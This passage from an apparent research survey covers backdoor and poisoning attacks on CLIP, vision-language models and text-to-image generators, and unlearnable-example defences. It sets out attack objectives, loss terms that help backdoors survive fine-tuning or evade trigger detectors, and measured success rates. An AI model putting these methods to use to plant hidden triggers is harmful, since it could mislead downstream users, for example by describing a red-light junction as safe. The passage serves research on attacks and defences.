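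BadEncoder changes only CLIP's image encoder, but it works in zero-shot classification because CLIP already embeds the reference photograph near the sentence for its class. Carlini and Terzis found a gap between zero-shot classifiers and linear probes that BadEncoder does not show, probably because BadEncoder moves triggered images towards a real photograph of the class rather than towards sentences.

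### One CLIP model, several uses

Besides classification, CLIP is used to search a picture collection with a text query, reorder a list of results, or choose the best of several candidate images. Testing a poisoned model only on the attacker's intended use may therefore reveal little about how the poisoning affects the others. *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) examined this by keeping each poisoned model fixed and changing only how a system uses it.

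For each combination of model and use, they specified which CLIP output the system reads, how the trigger enters, what counts as success for the attacker, and, where needed, a clean result for comparison. They marked a combination "not applicable" rather than scoring it zero when the trigger could not enter the system, such as a text trigger in a system that accepts only images.

They reproduced five attacks on a medium-sized CLIP model and tested them mainly on CIFAR-10. The attacks were BadEncoder, Carlini and Terzis's poisoned pairs, Yao and colleagues' ToxicTextCLIP, and two separate attacks called BadCLIP. Liang's BadCLIP tunes an image trigger to fit the target class's images and texts, while Bai's combines an image trigger with a learned prompt. All five attacks started from OpenAI's trained weights, so the results do not show how much poison an attacker would need when CLIP is trained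 from scratch.

| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier on frozen image features | Image–text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% |
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 9.7% | 100% | 0.1% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 9.7% | not applicable | 0.09% |

Xiang and colleagues combined poisoned encoders with clean ones to find out which half of CLIP carried each backdoor. For the first three attacks, a poisoned image encoder with a clean text encoder kept the success rate above 99.9%. A clean image encoder with a poisoned text encoder gave about 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. Bai's BadCLIP needed both its trigger and its prompt, and either alone gave about 10%. Its 100% success rate on frozen image features therefore probably comes from a test that kept the prompt, and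 may not apply to a classifier that uses image features alone.

The low retrieval scores may largely reflect which pictures and queries the test included, and Xiang and colleagues define their retrieval measure only loosely. Zero-shot classification and retrieval both compare image embeddings with text embeddings, so a patched picture that CLIP classifies as an aeroplane should also match a search for aeroplanes. An attacker might still be able to manipulate search results by uploading patched pictures to a collection that people search.

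The results for ToxicTextCLIP are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the reproduction, the target reached the top five search results in only 7.5% of cases, or 21.5% after adjustments to the attack, far below the 93% that Yao and colleagues reported for the top result alone. Because the reproduced backdoor hardly worked in its original setting, these results cannot show whether such backdoors spread to other uses.

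### A backdoor in the text encoder

None of the five attacks gave reliable control over text queries, so Xiang and colleagues built one that does. BadTextTower changes only CLIP's text encoder. When the made-up word "xbtd" appears before a query about cars, the query's embedding moves close to that of a query about aeroplanes. Other terms in the loss keep the embeddings of ordinary queries in place and prevent the trigger from attracting unrelated images. Like BadEncoder, the attack requires control of the model's weights.

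When the triggered car text was included among the usual class names, the model matched 99.1% of aeroplane pictures to it. A classifier that used only image features was almost unaffected, with an attack success rate of 0.17%. The researchers also ran 200 car queries on 5,000 COCO candidates, of which 250 were about aeroplanes. Adding the trigger increased the share of queries with an aeroplane as the top result by 52.5 percentage points. For one query, the highest-ranked aeroplane rose from 886th to first.

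The backdoor also affected a system whose other parts were clean. A clean image generator produced 500 groups of six pictures, each with one picture of the target, and CLIP chose the best match for a query. The clean CLIP model chose the target in 24.8% of groups, while the poisoned model, given a query with the trigger, chose it in every group. With the five earlier attacks, the rate stayed about the same or fell. A classifier on frozen image features would have shown almost no effect from BadTextTower, just as these text-based tests showed almost none from BadEncoder.

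However, an encoder can respond strangely to a text without having been tampered with. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched text encoders for hidden triggers and found features in OpenAI's official CLIP model that behave like backdoors, although nobody planted them.

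## Does a backdoor survive fine-tuning and reach larger systems?

Fine-tuning a poisoned encoder, instead of keeping it frozen, might erase its backdoor. Some users also build the encoder into a larger system that describes or generates images, where the backdoor has to change whole sentences or images, not just a class label.

### Why clean data may leave a trigger alone

Fine-tuning can easily remove poison that has no trigger. Yang, He and colleagues planted a link between sheep and aeroplanes in CLIP, but fine-tuning on clean data quickly undid it, probably because correctly captioned pictures of sheep contradict it. Ordinary data contains no pictures with the attacker's trigger, so it does not contradict a backdoor in the same way.

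A simplified encoder shows the effect. Suppose the encoder only multiplies an image x, written as a list of pixel values, by a matrix of weights W. Adding a trigger r changes the embedding from Wx to Wx + Wr, so the whole backdoor lies in the term Wr. One step of fine-tuning on clean images x_i changes that term by:

$$\Delta(Wr)=-\eta\sum_i g_i\,(x_i\cdot r)$$

Here η is the step size, and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of image i. The product x_i · r measures how much of the trigger's pattern that image contains. If no clean image contains any of it, the sum is zero and the backdoor stays intact no matter how long training lasts. Real encoders are nonlinear, and the weights that respond to a trigger also process ordinary images, so fine-tuning usually damages the backdoor somewhat.

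*CleanCLIP* (2023) proposed removing backdoors from CLIP by fine-tuning it on clean image-text pairs and randomly altered copies of them. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) reports that this method could not remove a backdoor triggered by stripes until the researchers added stripes to the alterations. Adding stripes still did not help against a trigger made of overlaid text.

In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared a range of attacks under the same fine-tuning. They started from OpenAI's trained CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and trained it further on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned to target the class "banana". They then fine-tuned all the weights for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs. The table shows how often zero-shot classification put triggered ImageNet pictures in the banana class.

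| Attack | Trigger | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | plain patch | 97.0% | 64.5% |
| SIG | stripes across the image | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| WaNet | slight warping of the image | 98.4% | 32.5% |
| BadEncoder | noise patch | 89.0% | 53.2% |
| BadCLIP | optimised patch | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| BadCLIP++, poisoned data only | optimised QR-style patch | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| BadCLIP++, with control of training | optimised QR-style patch | 99.99% | 99.99% |

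Even the plain patch kept about two-thirds of its success. The fine-tuning lowered a clean model's accuracy from 59.7% to 55.4%, so it was not especially gentle. Warping lost the most effectiveness, perhaps because it adds no pattern of its own and only shifts edges that ordinary pictures also contain.

A backdoor does not always survive, however. Sha and colleagues largely removed one in a single pass. The figures in the table apply only to zero-shot classification. With a linear probe trained on ImageNet, the plain patch worked on 0.2% of pictures even before fine-tuning, while the full version of BadCLIP++ worked on 87%.

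### Keeping the poisoned weights close to the clean ones

*BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack designed to resist fine-tuning. The attacker freezes a clean CLIP model and adjusts a patch until patched pictures have embeddings close to those of the target class's images and descriptions. The attacker then pairs patched pictures with varied captions about the class to make the poison. Because the clean model already places patched pictures near the target class, training on the poison needs to change the weights less.

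A small change to the weights is hard to undo for two reasons. First, the clean model already fits clean data well, so a poisoned model with nearly the same weights does too. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore has little to correct. Second, the patched pictures lie near real pictures of the target class. If that class is bananas, fine-tuning that keeps pictures of bananas close to captions about bananas will tend to keep the patched pictures close to those captions too.

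BadCLIP++ develops both ideas. Its trigger is a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white pattern, like a QR code, placed at a random position. The attacker adjusts the pattern so that triggered pictures form a tight cluster centred near pictures of real bananas. Instead of replacing a caption, the attacker inserts a phrase about a banana into it, which makes the poison less conspicuous but weaker. When Liang, Jing and colleagues used such captions with the original BadCLIP, its success rate before fine-tuning fell from 98.8% to 63.2%. Optimising the new trigger raised the rate to 91.8%. Choosing the 1,500 captions that best fitted the target class after the phrase was inserted raised it to 98.9%.

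An attacker who controls the training can add two more terms to the loss. One pulls the embeddings of each poisoned picture and its caption together. It is also meant to bring the model to a point where small changes in the weights hardly affect the backdoor. The other, called elastic weight consolidation, penalises distance from the clean weights:

$$L_{\mathrm{EWC}}=\sum_n F_n\,(\theta_n-\theta^0_n)^2$$

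θ_n is the n-th weight of the poisoned model, θ⁰_n is its value in the clean model, and F_n estimates how much the clean task depends on it. Weights that matter most for ordinary pictures therefore move least. With the first term alone, the attack's success after fine-tuning was 97.3%, and with both it was 99.99%.

Liang, Jing and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let g_b be the gradient of the loss on triggered examples and g_c the gradient on clean fine-tuning data. One fine-tuning step of size η changes the backdoor's loss by at most:

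$$-\eta\,\langle g_b,g_c\rangle+\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\eta^2\lVert g_c\rVert^2$$

The number κ limits how sharply the loss curves. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the first term is negative, and with small enough steps it outweighs the second. Clean fine-tuning would then strengthen the backdoor slightly instead of erasing it. This is guaranteed only for small steps near the poisoned weights.

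In their measurements, the gradients agreed in direction in 75% of batches for BadCLIP++ and 42% for BadCLIP. The average cosine for BadCLIP++ was only 0.035, an angle of about 88 degrees. The two gradients are almost perpendicular, so the clean data does little to strengthen or weaken the backdoor. This fits the simplified encoder better than the idea that fine-tuning helps the attacker.

Some of the effect that survives fine-tuning may not come from the poison. An optimised patch may partly fool even a clean model, as the tuned triggers of Sun and colleagues did when Chen, Gui and colleagues tested them, and fine-tuning cannot remove an effect that poisoning did not create. The main results for BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ do not include their triggers' success rates on a clean model, so they do not show how much of the surviving effect the poison caused.

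### What this means for an attacker who only adds data

The 99.99% success rate applies to an attack by a dishonest model publisher, because it depends on changing the victim's loss. Other attackers would have to use the version of BadCLIP++ that only poisons data. After plain fine-tuning, that version kept a success rate of 93.4%, about the same as BadCLIP, so controlling training adds only a few percentage points. Controlling training helps more against CleanCLIP, after which the data-only version worked on 81% of pictures and the full version on 99.98%.

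This attacker still designs the trigger using the same pretrained model that the victim goes on to train, and needs access to the whole dataset to choose the captions. Someone posting pictures on the web might have neither. The attacker may not need the same model, because poison designed with the ResNet-50 model also worked on 99% of pictures when Liang, Jing and colleagues used it on a CLIP vision transformer without the special loss terms. That test did not include later fine-tuning.

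The poison was also added after CLIP had already trained on about 400 million image-text pairs. A backdoor planted during that original training run would have to survive the rest of the run before any user fine-tuned the model, and these experiments do not test whether it would.

### From an image encoder to a system that answers questions

Vision-language models take pictures and text and reply in text. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, a small connecting network converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the reply. Developers often keep a published encoder frozen while they train the other parts, so a backdoor in the encoder can pass directly into the system.

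Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested this route with an attack called BadVision. They tried to make the system treat any picture containing the trigger as one target picture, such as a cat lying on a rug. This is harder than forcing a class label because the language model receives many more numbers describing the picture than CLIP's final embedding contains, sometimes over 40,000. It can use them to answer questions about colours, objects and background.

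The attacker needs the encoder's weights and a set of ordinary pictures, but no knowledge of the system that will use the encoder. Liu and Zhang used 5,000 pictures and worked in two stages. They first kept the encoder frozen and searched for a single faint pattern that moved the features of any picture towards those of the target. The pattern could change each colour value by at most 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. They then fixed the pattern and trained the encoder with three losses:

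- The first brings the features of triggered pictures close to those of the target picture.
- The second keeps the features of clean pictures where the original encoder put them, much as BadEncoder does.
- The third covers other faint patterns that push all pictures towards similar features. The encoder has to respond to these as the original did, which hides the backdoor from a detector that searches for such patterns.

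Like BadCLIP's optimised patch, the first stage reduces how far the weights have to move. With both stages, the average similarity between triggered pictures and the target was 0.85 for a CLIP encoder. When Liu and Zhang skipped the search for a pattern, the average similarity was only 0.66.

BadVision attacks the encoders of two open models, LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, and MiniGPT-4, which uses EVA. An attack counted as a success if the model's caption for a triggered picture mentioned the main subject of the target. Across pictures from five datasets, the success rate was 100% for LLaVA-1.5 and 98% to 99% for MiniGPT-4. With unmodified encoders, a similar faint pattern succeeded 10% to 53% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and at most 3% on MiniGPT-4, so most of the effect came from the altered weights. BadEncoder, adapted to the same goal, worked about as well as BadVision on MiniGPT-4 but only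 about 2% of the time on LLaVA-1.5.

The backdoor also affected question answering and object recognition. On eight tests covering these tasks and captioning, the trigger reduced LLaVA-1.5's scores by 77.6% on average, while scores on clean pictures fell by only 1.4 points. With the trigger, accuracy was still nearly 35% on two of the tests, but many of their questions needed only a yes or no. Accuracy on open-ended questions was 15%. In one example, a driver asks whether to keep going at a junction. The clean model's answer mentions the red light, while the backdoored model's answer describes a tree-lined road and says it is safe to continue.

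A poisoned encoder can carry its backdoor into several systems. Liu and Zhang spent eight hours making the backdoor for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and it worked equally well in the 13-billion-parameter version without further training. Fine-tuning the encoder does not necessarily remove the backdoor. After three passes over 30,000 clean pictures, the attack still succeeded about 94% of the time.

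In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) poisoned a vision-language model's tuning data and left its encoder clean. To make the model mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light, they subtly altered photographs of low-fuel lights so that the encoder gave them features like those of check-engine lights. They paired these photographs with accurate descriptions of low-fuel lights, so the language model learned to connect check-engine features with the wrong description. In some tests, as few as 50 poisoned samples alongside 3,500 clean ones were enough.

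Shadowcast needs no trigger at test time and no control of training, but it affects only the poisoned concept. In Liu and Zhang's rerun, the model described 86% of dog pictures as showing a cat when the poison used dogs, but only 3% of mixed pictures when the poison used random subjects.

### Generators that reuse a text encoder

Image generators often reuse a text encoder from an earlier model, so an attacker can compromise a generator by tampering with that encoder. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) introduced this kind of attack. A malicious provider alters a pretrained CLIP text encoder so that a chosen trigger changes how it encodes the prompt. Stable Diffusion then generates a scene the attacker has described, or adds an attribute such as a particular style. The attacker doesn't need to change the rest of the generator.

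An attacker can also put the backdoor in the cross-attention weights, which connect words with parts of the picture. Chen, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). Their trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and scene, which a user can phrase in many ways, and it worked in all their tests. Installing a clean text encoder would remove a backdoor in the encoder but not this one. Both attacks require access to the model's weights.

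### Damage without the trigger

Studies of backdoors usually check that the trigger works and that ordinary prompts still give good pictures on average. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found that these checks can miss serious damage. They used the Rickrolling method to make a trigger produce black-and-white pictures. Afterwards, a request without the trigger for a black-and-white photograph of a cat gave a colour picture.

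An average over many subjects can hide such failures. Suppose 5 of 1,000 test prompts ask for black-and-white pictures, and the backdoor lowers each of their scores by 40%. If all prompts had similar scores before, the overall average falls by only 0.2%.

Chen and Zhu therefore compared prompts related to the backdoor's target with unrelated ones. For each style, they combined 20 subjects with six descriptions of the style, which gave 120 related prompts, and wrote 120 matching prompts with neutral words such as "photo". They measured how far the attack had moved a prompt x with a semantic drift score:

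$$\mathrm{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\mathrm{clean}}(x),\,f_{\mathrm{bd}}(x)\big)$$

The two functions are the clean and backdoored text encoders. If their embeddings of a prompt have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the prompt's drift score is 0.1.

On average, related prompts drifted 9.4 times as much as neutral ones when the target was black-and-white, 3.2 times as much when it was a blurry style, and 1.5 times as much for a backdoor aimed at dogs. These ratios show where the damage is concentrated, but neutral prompts drifted so little that even a high ratio may not mean a spoiled picture. To check for that, Chen and Zhu also generated pictures with both models from the same random starting noise and used a separate, clean CLIP model to compare how well each picture matched its prompt.

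They attribute the drift to the attack's two aims. Training is meant to pull triggered prompts towards the target while keeping the target's own embedding in place, and this combination distorts the region around the target. In their measurements, small changes in wording altered the drift more near the target than elsewhere, and the drift followed only a few directions. This explains why related prompts suffer most, but not why a backdoor for black-and-white pictures makes the model worse at drawing such pictures on request.

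### Which routes need only poisoned data?

Some CLIP backdoors planted through poisoned data alone survived fine-tuning, including those from BadCLIP and the simpler version of BadCLIP++, although these attacks introduced the poison after CLIP's original training. Shadowcast also requires only poisoned data, but it changes how a vision-language model interprets a clean encoder's output. BadVision, the Rickrolling attack and the cross-attention attack require an attacker to alter the model directly.

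Liu and Zhang tried data poisoning as a route through a frozen image encoder and found little effect. They applied the methods of Carlini and Terzis and of BadCLIP to two CLIP encoders and measured how close triggered pictures came to the target picture. The average similarity rose from 0.12 to 0.13 for one encoder and from 0.23 to at most 0.27 for the other. They suggest that captions link a trigger to a general category but leave out the detail needed to imitate a specific picture. However, an attacker who only wants a vision-language model to name the wrong kind of object might need a much looser match, and the similarity scores do not measure whether that attack would work.

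There is less evidence for text encoders. Chen and Zhu also trained a generator on 100 mislabelled pet photographs to imitate Nightshade, and again found more drift in related prompts than in neutral ones. The drift score would have been zero if the text encoder had stayed fixed, so the training must have changed the encoder. Trainers normally keep the encoder fixed, so this result may not apply to most generators.

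## Can poison make unlabelled images useless for training?

Unlike targeted poisoning and backdoors, availability poisoning aims to make the whole model perform badly. A saboteur could use it against a company that collects training images from the web. An image owner could use it for protection, by adding faint noise to pictures before publishing them so that they are of little use for training. Researchers call these altered pictures unlearnable examples. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) gives the example of a medical institution that shares X-rays but wants to stop others from extracting sensitive information.

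### Noise that replaces a label

Researchers first designed unlearnable examples for supervised learning, where a classifier trains on labelled images. One common method, error-minimising noise, produces similar noise for images of the same class. The classifier can then reduce its training loss by recognising the noise instead of the object, and it fails on test images without the noise.

Contrastive training uses no labels, so the encoder isn't trained to recognise classes. It has to match two views of one image and, in SimCLR, tell them apart from views of other images, even those in the same class. Strong cropping and colour changes also damage the poisoning noise. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that error-minimising noise cut a supervised classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 14.7%, but lowered SimCLR's by only 0.2 percentage points.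 Someone could therefore still use the protected images by training an encoder without labels and then adding a classifier.

In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) tested SimCLR against 13 poisons built for supervised learning. Ten left its accuracy between 86% and 91%. The other three, which use noise designed to make an existing classifier misclassify an image, reduced it to between 37% and 48%. But He, Zha and Katabi measured an accuracy of 81.5% with a poison of this kind.

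He, Zha and Katabi trained their linear probes on clean labelled images, while Wang, Zhu and Gao used the poisoned ones, reasoning that an unauthorised collector has no others. A probe trained on poisoned embeddings may not fit clean images even if the encoder is still good. Wang, Zhu and Gao confirmed that clean labelled images weaken these poisons, including their own. Such images of dogs and cars are easy to find, but there may be none of a private person's face.

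### Contrastive Poisoning

He, Zha and Katabi designed Contrastive Poisoning to attack the matching task itself. The attacker trains an encoder and adjusts the noise at the same time, both to the same end:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\delta:\,\lVert\delta(x)\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta(x_i)\}_{i=1}^{B}\big)\right]$$

Here f_θ is the encoder, x₁ to x_B are the images in a batch, δ(x_i) is the noise added to image x_i, and L_CL is the ordinary contrastive loss. The limit ε keeps every change to a colour value within 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. Both minimisations make the training task easier. If the noise alone makes the loss small, training does little to make the encoder learn from the picture.

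The attacker alternates between updating the encoder and updating the noise. To update the noise, the attacker has to work out how a change in a pixel would affect the loss after the image has been cropped and recoloured. Let v = t₁(x + δ) and w = t₂(x + δ) be the two views of an image, and let J₁ and J₂ be the matrices of derivatives of these views with respect to the noise. The gradient is then:

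$$\nabla_\delta L=J_1^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}+J_2^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

For example, brightening a view by a factor of 1.2 multiplies its contribution by 1.2, and a pixel outside the crop contributes nothing. After each step, the attacker clips the noise to keep it within the limit.

Ordinary MoCo and BYOL training sends no gradient through the slowly updated copy of the encoder, so noise calculated the same way would miss one of the two gradient terms. He, Zha and Katabi kept both terms. Their noise reduced the victim's accuracy to 55.1% for MoCo v2 and 59.6% for BYOL, compared with 74.8% and 79.9% for noise calculated from one term.

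The noise comes in two versions. Sample-wise noise differs for each image and needs no labels. Class-wise noise is the same for all images of a class, so the attacker must know each image's class. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes when every training image was poisoned and the attacker used the same training method as the victim.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
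|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 91.8% | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 91.8% | 55.1% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 92.2% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 63.6% | 19.9% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo v2 | 65.2% | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 65.3% | 41.9% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 69.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% |

The damage extends to other tasks. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise reached 43% accuracy on STL-10, although the probe was trained on clean images. An encoder trained without the noise reached 78%. But the ImageNet-100 encoder kept more than two-thirds of its accuracy even when all its training images were poisoned.

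The effect of sample-wise noise also depends on whether the attacker guesses the victim's training method. Noise made with SimCLR left accuracy at 82% for MoCo v2 and 85% for BYOL. Class-wise noise made with BYOL reduced accuracy to between 57% and 62% for all three methods.

### Matching views by their noise

He, Zha and Katabi tracked the two parts of SimCLR's loss separately and found that the poison mainly corrupts the part that pulls two views of an image together, not the part that spreads different images apart. The poisoned encoder had learned to match the noise instead of the pictures. It gave two views of a poisoned image almost identical embeddings, with a cosine distance near zero, while the distance between two views of a clean image could be as large as one.

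Class-wise noise may be weaker against SimCLR and MoCo v2 because these methods train the encoder to tell images apart. All images in a class carry the same pattern, so the pattern cannot help the encoder separate them, and the encoder still has to learn something from their content. BYOL does not have to separate images, and it is the only method in the table for which class-wise noise did more damage than sample-wise noise.

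### Poisoning training with and without labels

A collector who has labels can choose whichever kind of training works better. When Ren and colleagues trained a supervised classifier on images with sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning, it still reached 93% accuracy. Class-wise noise reduces supervised accuracy to about 10%, but it is easier to remove because averaging the images of a class can reveal it.

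Ren and colleagues combined the two aims by adding a second term to the contrastive objective. For M classes, it is:

$$L_S=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{ij}}$$

σ_i is the average distance of class i's noise patterns from their centre, and d_ij is the distance between the centres of classes i and j. If two classes each have a spread of 1 and their centres are 10 apart, the ratio is 0.2. Minimising it gives each class a tight, separate cluster of noise that a classifier can easily learn, while each image keeps some noise of its own for the contrastive task.

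Wang, Zhu and Gao found a faster approach. They calculated noise against a supervised classifier while applying the strong crops, colour changes and greyscale conversion used in contrastive training. Training a classifier on images altered this way also reduced the contrastive loss, so noise that makes one task easier tends to make the other easier too. Greyscale conversion mattered most for their version of error-minimising noise. Strengthening it alone lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 83.5% to 58.7%, while stronger cropping alone did not help. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 took 2.7 hours, compared with 8.5 for the method of Ren and colleagues and 48 for Contrastive Poisoning.

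A third method changes whole images with filters. In *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026) blur all images of a class with the same random filter, then fit a second filter that restores the original pixels as well as possible. The restoration is imperfect and leaves traces specific to the class. These run through the whole image, so they survive cropping.

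| Poison on CIFAR-10 | Supervised accuracy | SimCLR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise, tested by Ren and colleagues | 15% | 90% |
| Contrastive Poisoning, sample-wise, tested by Ren and colleagues | 93% | 48% |
| Combined objective, Ren and colleagues | 11% | 52% |
| Error-minimising noise with strong alterations, Wang, Zhu and Gao | 19% | 52% |
| Imperfect restoration, Huang and colleagues | 10% | 43% |

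The SimCLR figures make the combined objective look more effective than it is, because its noise was made with SimCLR. When Wang, Zhu and Gao trained BYOL on the same images, it reached 80% accuracy, compared with 58% on images with their own noise.

On ImageNet-100, imperfect restoration cut the accuracy of four view-matching methods from 71–76% on clean images to 8–12%. Huang and colleagues report 19% for Contrastive Poisoning on the same dataset, but they trained that model on only a fifth of the images, which would lower its accuracy even without poison. Their filters also change the images noticeably, with filtered images scoring 0.78 on a standard scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical.

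### Protecting captioned pictures

CLIP-style training poses another problem because captions vary far more than class labels. In *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) argue that a model often cannot learn a simple link between image noise alone and such varied captions. They therefore also add three or five words to the start of each caption. Their method repeatedly trains a stand-in CLIP model, adjusts the noise, and swaps the added words for others that lower the loss. A model trained on this data can match images to captions by linking the noise to the added words.

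They trained CLIP models from scratch on three small collections. The table shows how often the right caption appeared among the first ten results for a clean test image.

| Training data | Clean | Image noise only | Noise and five words | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K | 22.7% | 13.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Flickr30K | 46.5% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| COCO | 65.1% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

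The added words made a large difference on Flickr8K, the smallest dataset, but on COCO the image noise provided nearly all of the protection. The words are also conspicuous. One protected caption about a man and two dogs begins "Conde matsu grinding", and Liu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a collector might delete such words. More natural openings, such as "There he saw", gave weaker protection.

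In their most realistic test, a collector fine-tunes OpenAI's CLIP on face photographs of 200 people to find a person's name from a new photograph. With unprotected photographs, the right name was among the first ten results 81% of the time for a ResNet-50 encoder and 94% for a vision transformer. With protected photographs and three added words, the rate fell to 7% for the ResNet but only to 93% for the transformer. The noise had been made with a ResNet-50, but that alone does not explain the failure on the transformer, because similar noise worked on a vision transformer trained from scratch. An owner cannot know which pretrained model a collector will choose. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) extends this line of work to the fine-tuning of large vision-language models.

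### What happens when some images are clean

Nearly all these results assume that every training image is poisoned. He, Zha and Katabi also trained SimCLR on a mixture of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images and, for comparison, on only the clean images in that mixture.

| Poisoned images (rate) | Clean part alone | With sample-wise poison | With class-wise poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (100%) | – | 44.9% | 68.0% |
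| 45,000 (90%) | 70.6% | 59.1% | 76.5% |
| 40,000 (80%) | 78.6% | 72.2% | 80.7% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 85.2% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 10,000 (20%) | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| 2,500 (5%) | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.8% |

A saboteur needs a model trained on the mixture to do worse than one trained on the clean images alone. With sample-wise noise, it did 11.5 percentage points worse when 90% of the images were poisoned, but only 1.5 points worse at 50% and no worse at 20%. An owner who wants protection needs the model trained on the mixture to do no better than the one trained on the clean images. Class-wise noise did not achieve this at any poisoning rate, so the collector still gained something from the protected images.

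Protection against supervised training has the same weakness. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Huang and colleagues measured accuracies of 86% to 88% for eight protection methods, including their own. A classifier trained on the clean images alone reached 77%, so adding the protected images raised accuracy by at least eight points. Huang and colleagues nevertheless consider the accuracies with and without the protected images similar, and take this as a sign that the protection itself has not failed.

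Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) also report in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* that unlearnability disappears when clean images are mixed in. Their alternative method raises the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the data, and they report that it remains effective in mixtures. The Bayes error depends on labels, so the method's guarantee does not directly cover encoders trained without them.

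### Removing or avoiding the noise

A collector can also try to clean the images. Adding slight random noise during training restored SimCLR's accuracy to 90% under class-wise Contrastive Poisoning, but only to 54% under the sample-wise version. He, Zha and Katabi had more success with matrix completion, which randomly deletes a quarter of the pixels and estimates them from the broader pattern of the image. It restored accuracy to 86% under sample-wise poisoning and 88% under class-wise poisoning. Adversarial training, which teaches the encoder to ignore small changes designed to mislead it, reached 79% for sample-wise and 82% for class-wise.

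Purification before training works about as well. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) reports accuracies of about 86% for SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL after purifying images protected with Contrastive Poisoning. Wang, Zhu and Gao used a diffusion model to clean images protected with noise they had designed themselves, which raised SimCLR's accuracy from 32–52% to 80–83%. None of these methods fully restores the roughly 90% accuracy of clean training, but the resulting encoders are clearly usable. The owner cannot improve the noise on copies that a collector already has.

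The imperfect restoration poison may be harder to remove. Huang and colleagues tested countermeasures only on supervised training, where greyscale conversion combined with heavy JPEG compression raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to just 29%, and adversarial training raised it to 32%. They did not test purification with a diffusion model.

Collectors may not need to clean their images if they start from a pretrained model. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of unlearnable CIFAR-10 images on supervised classifiers. Classifiers trained from scratch reached 12% to 18% accuracy. Those that started from pretrained weights, with the first two blocks of the network frozen, reached 43% to 79%, compared with 91% for clean images. The frozen layers had learned to respond to the broad shapes of natural images and passed on little of the finer noise. Noise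 designed for one set of pretrained weights worked better against those weights but lost much of its effect against others. The researchers propose a new kind of noise that imitates natural features in the early layers.

Even when protection works, it may cover only one task. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) found that unlearnable images remained useful for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel by what it shows.

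### Why backdoors need so little poison

Carlini and Terzis sometimes made CLIP misclassify a chosen image by poisoning three of 3 million image-caption pairs, and they planted a backdoor by poisoning 300. In the SimCLR experiment above, poisoning 25,000 of 50,000 images lowered accuracy by only eight percentage points, mostly because the model had fewer clean images to learn from.

Clean images contain no evidence against a backdoor, so a few hundred poisoned samples can be the only evidence the encoder gets about it. Availability poisoning, however, has to stop the encoder from learning about ordinary pictures, and every clean image helps it learn about them. The encoder can also learn both to match poisoned images by their noise and to match clean images by their content, and only the second ability matters on clean test images.

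Large datasets also contain many more images than an encoder needs to be useful. In He, Zha and Katabi's experiment, discarding half the images lowered SimCLR's score by less than seven points. Poisoning half of a dataset the size of LAION-400M would mean altering about 200 million images, and might do little more harm than removing them.

An owner who only wants to hide one subject does not need to control the whole dataset. Artists' tools such as Glaze and Nightshade have a similarly narrow aim. A person who protects every published photograph of their own face has poisoned all the training images of that face, even if they are a tiny share of the dataset. But an encoder can learn about faces in general from other people's photographs, and may then be able to tell this person apart even if it learned nothing from the protected ones.

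## Why can one prompt be poisoned with about a hundred images?

To change what a text-to-image generator draws for "dog", an attacker has to outweigh only the clean pictures of dogs and similar animals, which make up a small share of the training data.

### How thinly the data covers each concept

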